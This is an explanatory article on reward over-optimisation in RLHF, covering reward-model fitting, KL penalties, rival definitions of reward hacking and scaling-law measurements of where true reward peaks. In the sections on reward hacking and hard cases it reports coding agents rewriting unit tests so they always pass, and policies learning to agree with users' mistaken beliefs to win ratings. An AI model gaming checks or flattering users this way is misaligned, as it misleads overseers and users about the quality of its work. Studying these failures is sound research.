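# Reward Over-Optimisation in Online Reinforcement Learning, and How to Monitor for It

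## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which are hard to define but which most readers can recognise when they compare two replies. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well with it. Reward over-optimisation occurs when this last stage goes too far and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

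The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this pattern in 2022, with roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Later recipes have more stages and use far more data, but the three steps are still recognisable.

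### The starting model and the comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$.

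A pretrained model only continues text. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good responses until it reliably answers, then keep a frozen copy, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Reinforcement learning starts from this policy, and developers measure how far the trained policy drifts from it.

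Next come the human raters. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Asking for a mark out of ten would seem to yield more information, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute numbers. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful. (They actually showed raters four responses at a time, so that the effort of reading the prompt went further. Pairs are the more common format.)

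### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small new output layer. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $\hat r(x, y)$, instead of next-token probabilities.

To connect that number with the raters' choices, researchers borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths noisily. For two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

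$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the choices that raters really made as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

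The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points below. The correction to the weights is much larger in the second case.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, as Lambert points out. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a response that scores 3.2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2.5 on another. Developers have to set the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model so that the starting model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. On that scale, a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the starting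 model's mean.

The comparisons also limit where we have reason to trust the scores. Raters see responses from the starting model, or from a few similar models, and the reward model is fitted to their comparisons of those responses. It can still score text unlike those responses, but such scores are extrapolations that no rater has checked. Ziegler and colleagues described this problem as distributional shift, in which a reward model fitted to one policy's samples ends up scoring samples from a very different policy.

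### The training loop

With a reference policy and a reward model in hand, developers can run the reinforcement learning itself. Each round goes as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the current policy writes one or more responses to each.
2. The reward model, whose weights normally stay fixed throughout, scores each finished response.
3. The program subtracts from each score an estimate of what the policy could have expected to score on that prompt. The remainder is called the advantage.
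4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The next round starts from the changed policy.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the policy's weights and $A$ for the advantage, the basic update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. The advantage sets how far they move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Unlike in fine-tuning, the policy gets no example answer to copy, so all the information about quality comes from the score.

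Training requires many scores, which is the main reason to use a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million responses. For their style tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, they fitted the reward model to as few as 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 responses it then scored.

Much of this training uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, PPO, which takes several update steps on each batch of data. PPO clips the objective so that, until fresh data arrive, changing an action's probability by more than, say, 20% in the favoured direction brings no further gain. A separate learned network, the value function, estimates the expected score.

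*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant that uses less memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO omits the extra network and instead estimates the expected score from a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. Scores of 101, 102, 103 and 106 would give the same advantages, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect them.

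Researchers use "online" to mean two different things. In one usage, training is online because the current policy writes fresh responses at every step. Direct preference optimisation, in its usual form, instead trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs with no separate reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to mean that raters kept labelling the policy's newest responses during training. In their online runs, they refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. They called a run with a frozen reward model "offline", even though the policy wrote new text throughout. Below, online RL has the first meaning, usually with a frozen reward model.

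### The objective and the KL penalty

Developers rarely train for the score alone. They also charge the policy for moving away from the reference, and the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the training set and $y$ a response that the current policy writes to it.
- $\hat r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for that response, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over prompts and responses.
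- $w$ is the reward weight, which multiplies the score before anything else is added or subtracted. Papers with a single reward usually leave it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.
- $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, averaged over prompts.
- $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, the price of each unit of that movement.

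A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. The objective's exact solution is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring responses. Lambert describes this kind of KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain the optimisation in RLHF as of 2026.

For a single prompt, the definition of KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

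Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes each of them half the time. After some training, the policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Two identical distributions have a KL of zero. A policy that wrote A every time would have a KL of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum in this example.

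KL depends heavily on how likely the response was under the reference policy. Had the reference policy written A only 1% of the time, moving to 90% would have given a KL of 3.8 nats, about ten times as much. KL also depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL is not a true distance, though many practitioners call it one. RLHF normally uses the direction shown here. Lambert explains that this direction heavily penalises a policy for putting much probability on text that is unlikely under the reference policy.

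Real prompts allow too many responses to list, so the software estimates KL from the responses that the policy writes. For each response, it subtracts the log-probability under the reference from the log-probability under the policy, and then it averages the differences. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for one experiment. At that distance, a response from the policy is, on a geometric average, $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Their responses were 24 tokens long, so each token was about 1.4 times as probable on the same kind of average.

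This penalty differs from the clipping in PPO. The KL penalty depends on how far the policy has drifted in total since the start of training, while clipping restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Implementations apply the penalty in different places. Ziegler and colleagues, who used PPO, subtracted it from each response's reward, whereas GRPO normally includes it as a separate term in the training objective.

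### Learned rewards, programmatic rewards and Goodhart's law

Developers also get learned rewards by using a language model as a judge, instead of fitting a network to human comparisons. They give the judge written instructions, the user's question and one or more responses, and ask for a verdict. They may also have it mark each item in a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt (for example, that the answer mentions the drug's main side effect and stays under 200 words). The verdict or the marks become the reward. This reward is still learned, even when no human rater is involved, because it comes from a trained network's assessment of a text.

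Programmatic rewards come from a fixed rule. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO set-up in which a verifier gives a response 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the rule can be whether a program passes its unit tests. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rule can also have loopholes, but it applies in the same way to every response, however strange, and involves no extrapolation from past preferences. However, few of the things people want from a written answer can be reduced to a rule. Ziegler and colleagues used human judgements for tasks on which programmatic rewards were poor proxies for the real goal. Some systems use both kinds of reward. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined verifiable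 rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general use.

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whatever its source. The true reward is how good a response is by the standard the developers care about, and nobody observes it directly. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In RLHF, this means a policy's true reward can fall while its proxy reward is still rising.

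## What counts as over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a stage of a training run. It begins when true reward passes its peak, and it lasts for as long as proxy reward keeps rising while true reward stays below that peak. Write $P_t$ for the average proxy reward at checkpoint $t$ (a saved copy of the policy), $T_t$ for the average true reward on the same prompts, and $t^*$ for the checkpoint at which true reward is highest. A later checkpoint $t$ is over-optimised if

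$$P_t > P_{t^*} \quad \text{and} \quad T_t < T_{t^*}.$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation in nearly the same way, as a regime in which raising proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The paper tracks progress by how much KL divergence the policy is allowed, whereas the definition above uses training time.

In an invented example, a model can give only three responses to a prompt: a padded answer (A), a concise one (B) and gibberish (C). The reward model scores them 2, 1 and −3. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and −3, so the reward model's only ranking error is putting A above B. The policy starts by giving each response a third of the time, and training shifts probability in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

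| Checkpoint | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Both rewards rise at first as the policy produces less gibberish. Once the gibberish is gone, the policy can raise its score only by replacing B with A, and true reward falls from then on.

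To see this, we need a standard separate from the proxy, because a developer who judged the run with the same reward model would see five steadily improving checkpoints. We also need to measure more than one checkpoint. Checkpoint 4 has a proxy reward of 2.00 and a true reward of 1.00, but a run in which true reward climbed steadily to 1.00 would give the same figures. Comparing only checkpoint 4 with the reference doesn't help either, since both rewards are higher than at the start.

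### Problems that look similar

True reward often rises by less than proxy reward without ever falling. By checkpoint 2 the policy has gained 1.56 in proxy reward and 1.44 in true reward, so it is still improving despite the shortfall. The literature does not always distinguish this kind of shortfall from a fall in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduces the term for optimisation that eventually harms the true objective. But it also measures the amount of over-optimisation by the gap between the proxy score and a gold score, which comes from a second reward model standing in for human judgement. That gap can widen even while every checkpoint is better than the last. It is also meaningful only if both rewards use the same unit, whereas we can recognise a rise or fall in true reward in any unit.

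A reward model may also overfit its training comparisons, predicting those well and new ones badly. This fault exists before any policy trains against the reward model, and developers can find it by testing the reward model on held-out comparisons. A good result on that test does not rule out over-optimisation, because the policy later produces responses unlike those in the comparisons.

In unstable training, updates are too large or too noisy and the policy breaks down, often into repetition. Proxy reward usually drops or fluctuates too, so the problem is visible in the training curve. A sudden fall in true reward is not enough to diagnose instability. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which true reward collapsed abruptly while proxy reward kept rising.

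Training can also erode skills that the training prompts never exercise. A model trained only to summarise English news may get worse at translating French. The reward model might have scored those bad translations correctly, but training never gave it any to score. A wider set of prompts would help with this problem, but not much with over-optimisation, where the reward model gives the wrong scores to responses it receives. Measuring both rewards on the same prompts distinguishes the two problems.

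Reward hacking, in its wide sense, covers any way of gaining reward without doing what the developers intended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) treats over-optimisation as one of several forms of reward hacking. It also includes coding agents that rewrite a unit test so that it always passes, where the reward comes from a broken programmatic check and no learned reward model is involved. A single transcript of an agent editing the test is enough to establish reward hacking, but establishing over-optimisation requires measuring how two averages move over a run.

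### Rival formal definitions

Skalse and colleagues define a property of two reward functions instead of a property of a run. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward under each. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Checkpoints 2 and 4 in the table are such a pair, so the example's two rewards are hackable. They would still be hackable if training had stopped at checkpoint 2, because the definition covers every possible policy, including those that training never reaches.

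Very few useful proxies pass this test. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must choose one of the eight fixed combinations of rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly, as language models do. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and gets a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 on average but gets an average proxy reward of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

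The general reason is that average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. We can picture policies as points in a region and each reward as a slope across it. Unless two slopes run in the same direction, some small step from any point inside the region goes up one and down the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies fills a region with volume, and neither of two rewards can be hacked as a proxy for the other, then both must rank all the policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not avoid this result, since that set also has volume.

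Skalse and colleagues claim that, for any finite set of policies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any two rewards that both distinguish between them either rank them the same way or are hackable.

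Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". This means proxies normally fail their test, so it can't be used to distinguish a good training run from a bad one. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair of reward functions is far from a guarantee of hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the policy that training produces. Hacking occurs when that policy has a lower true reward than a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. The definition applies only if the proxy was reasonable, meaning that it correlates positively with true reward over the base policy's behaviour. The paper includes this condition because maximising the true reward with its sign reversed would also lower true reward, and it would be odd to call that hacking. The peak-based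 definition has no such condition and would count a run on a reversed reward as over-optimised from the first step, so the condition is worth borrowing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the *Correlated Proxies* definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

In the example, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.93 under the reference policy. The run ends at a true reward of 1.00, above the starting value of 0, so no hacking has occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But the policy has lost almost a third of the gain it had made by checkpoint 2, and the definition doesn't count a fall from the peak if the true reward stays above its starting value.

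A run can cross both. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C were −1, 4 and −3. The correlation would still be positive, at 0.58, and the policy would train exactly as before, since training depends only on the proxy. True reward would now peak at 1.22 and end at −1.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran an RLHF experiment with a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, while policies trained with no penalty for drifting from it had a median of 9.16 over five runs. Because these results cover only finished policies, they establish hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it but don't show where true reward peaked.

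The right threshold depends on the decision. Developers should use the start when deciding whether to release the trained model in place of the reference. To decide when to stop training, they need the peak, because a final model that is better than the reference may still be worse than it was thousands of steps earlier.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward peaks. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. For one prompt and one response, this is just the probability of each possible response, so the policies in the example fill a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in one direction across the triangle, and here those directions are 22° apart. As long as the angle is below 90° and the policy is inside the triangle,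 a step in the proxy's direction also raises true reward.

Eventually the policy reaches the edge where C has zero probability. It cannot leave the triangle, so it turns and follows the edge towards A, which lowers true reward. Larger problems have many more boundaries, and each turn at a boundary could lower true reward again. This risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small.

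Real training follows the path of steepest increase only roughly, but the hump doesn't depend on that path. If the policy instead follows the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective as $\beta$ is gradually lowered, true reward in the example still rises smoothly to about 1.26 and then declines towards 1.

Karwowski and colleagues also measure the size of the drop. They rescale true reward so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtract the true reward under maximum optimisation pressure from the highest true reward reached. (Their printed formula reverses this subtraction, though they treat drops as positive.) The run in the table has a drop of 0.09. They ran experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, with randomly generated pairs of rewards, and found a drop in 19.3% of the experiments.

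That percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. It does show that an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a fall. Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline in quality "a structural guarantee", which seems too strong.

### Hard cases

Whether a policy counts as over-optimised depends on what its developers care about. Suppose a policy learns to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, and raters like its answers better as a result. If the developers care about accuracy, the policy is over-optimised, because true reward falls while its ratings improve. It would not be over-optimised if the standard were the raters' approval, since proxy and true reward would then rise together.

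Another awkward case is a run in which true reward levels off but never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) includes this case, describing over-optimisation as proxy performance increasing while true quality "plateaus or even deteriorates". The stricter definition excludes it, because stopping early would save computation without giving a better model.

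There is a theoretical reason to distinguish a plateau in true reward from a decline. In a simplified model of preference learning, Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward. The limit depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and additional KL divergence cannot raise it. This limit implies that true reward must stop rising, but not that it must then fall.

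A plateau in win rate can be hard to tell apart from a fall. With 400 comparisons at each of two checkpoints, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall of that size could easily look like a plateau.

Direct preference methods are harder to classify, because one might expect over-optimisation to need both a separate reward model and fresh responses from the policy, and these methods use neither. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference policy.

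Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A correction for length, which these methods are known to exploit, did not remove this rise and fall.

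A hump across values of $\beta$ comes from comparing the end points of different runs, so it doesn't meet the definition by itself. But Rafailov and colleagues also tracked the 6.9-billion-parameter models during training. Most of those with a loose KL constraint reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the data, then got worse while KL kept growing.

The proxy in such a run can be taken as DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which the training objective fits to the preference pairs. Its average over the policy's own responses is exactly $\beta$ times the KL. So when KL rises in a run with fixed $\beta$, the average implicit reward rises too, and these runs technically fit the definition. I would not rely on this heavily, because the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does, unlike a frozen reward model. Rafailov and colleagues say that reward hacking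 is not well defined for these methods. The evidence that quality falls is stronger, though it depends on GPT-4's judgement.

They trace the problem to how little the preference pairs constrain the policy. For example, a dataset might compare the first two of three possible responses twice, with opposite preferences. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which no rater has seen. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the pair became less probable.

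## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

How far a policy can be optimised before true reward peaks depends on the reward model, the comparisons used to train it and the optimisation method. Researchers have been measuring this since 2020, at first with human raters and later mostly with larger reward models, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

### Early measurements, 2020 to 2022

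In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how hard they could optimise against a reward model, they used PPO to train policies with different KL coefficients. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, so policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less. One policy had a KL of 250 nats, which is over 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary. On a geometric average, each token was about 180 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. At Ziegler and colleagues'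 8-nat target, the ratio was about 1.4.

Each point on this curve comes from a separate run, and the reward model was an earlier version of the one used for the paper's main results. For those results, the researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.05, and labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the originals 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The experiment gives no evidence that this policy had passed its peak. The curve is still valuable because people judged the summaries, whereas most later experiments use a model as the judge.

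Stiennon and colleagues also optimised against ROUGE, a fixed formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. When they drew many summaries and kept those with the highest ROUGE, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of their reward models. A measure that works on ordinary text can also become useless on the text that optimisation produces. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised models' summaries. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models' agreement was 62%.

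In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against the first model only and used the second to check the results, like a test set in supervised learning. This avoided the cost of new ratings. In one set of runs, policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters all trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

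The two reward models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

The two scores can diverge while true reward is still rising, so this experiment doesn't locate a peak. The 150,000 figure may also be too high. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models may share some errors, since both learned from the same kind of data, and a shared error opens no gap between their scores. In a related experiment, crowdworkers compared policy snapshots from different points in training. The policies improved significantly, but not in line with the reward models' predictions.

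Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of each run, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy alters average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters KL in proportion to its square. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy writes each half the time. Raising the probability of the first response to 60% gives a KL of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain in average reward but gives a KL of 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The argument would fail if the starting policy were already at a maximum of the reward, where small changes make almost no difference to it, but there is no reason to expect the policy to be there before any training on the reward.

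### A gold reward model in place of people

The straight line describes proxy reward only. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022, OpenAI researchers plotted true reward against √KL as well. This was feasible because a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human raters.

The gold model produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons by always marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. The gold model then scored the results on a scale where the starting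 policy averages 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1.

In both cases gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

- $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy.
- $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gain rises at first.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse. It is a fitted constant and is not the KL coefficient, even though both go by the same letter.

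The two methods have different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also depend on the proxy.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it extrapolated well when they ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The KL for best-of-$n$ is exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this extended the range from 5.9 nats to 10. The RL formula has weaker support, because they chose its form after seeing the full RL curves. It also cannot be right near the start of training, since its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. The alternatives they tried with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

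These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would probably prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model's ranking is questionable here too.

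### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could bear more optimisation. With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. In the RL runs, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy, so a larger proxy made the early gains last longer without making them steeper.

More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and a smaller fall, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over one set of comparisons gave the same gold score as a single pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

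The researchers suspected that a reward model's robustness to optimisation ultimately depends on how well it predicts held-out comparisons. If so, two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through size or through data. The researchers describe their evidence for this as weak.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. Against the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment covered only these two policy sizes.

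A safe KL for best-of-$n$ is no guide to a safe KL for PPO, which used far more KL both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Best-of-$n$ searches among responses that the starting policy already writes, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, although PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher.

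*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* names as its main limitation that these results measure only how far the proxies depart from the gold model, and not how far the gold model departs from people. The gold model and its proxies had the same architecture, so they may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person. The labels also had no noise, unlike human labels. Because of these differences, the shape of the curves is more trustworthy than any particular number of nats.

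### Where the formula puts the peak

At the peak of the RL curve, its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of $\beta d_{\text{peak}}$. The gain falls to zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. Since KL is $d^2$, the policy returns to its starting quality at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL.

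Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (invented values). Gold reward then peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations. At about 148 nats, the gain has fallen back to zero.

Every RL curve has the same shape when $d$ and the gain are each divided by their values at the peak. At $d = c\,d_{\text{peak}}$, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is $c(1 - \ln c)$ for RL and $c(2 - c)$ for best-of-$n$.

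| KL as a multiple of the peak's KL | Share of maximum gain, RL | Share of maximum gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | below zero |

The top of the RL curve is fairly flat. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the gain, and overshooting to twice the ideal loses about 8%, but overshooting to four times the ideal loses much more. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700 if the pattern continued that far. Best-of-$n$ is safer in practice, despite its steeper curve, because raising KL takes so many samples. If its peak were at $n = 100$, the gain would vanish only at about 5 million samples.

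The peak is hard to predict from the early part of a run because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106, and the maximum gain would rise from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest error in fitting $\beta$ therefore causes a large error in the estimated stopping point. This sensitivity also helps explain why a larger reward model can be worthwhile even if it lowers $\beta$ only a little.

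The formula is best treated as a convenient description. *RePO* (2025) fits it to GPT-4 win rates for a preference-learning method that has no separate reward model and doesn't calculate KL. It replaces $d$ with the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses, and reports an accurate fit. Since the formula has two free constants and also fits with such a different variable, its accuracy probably reflects how easy it is to fit a smooth curve that rises and then falls, rather than a law about KL.

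### The ceiling set by the preference data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the most KL that the policy may use. The precise upper bound is

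$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The model treats each response's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution.

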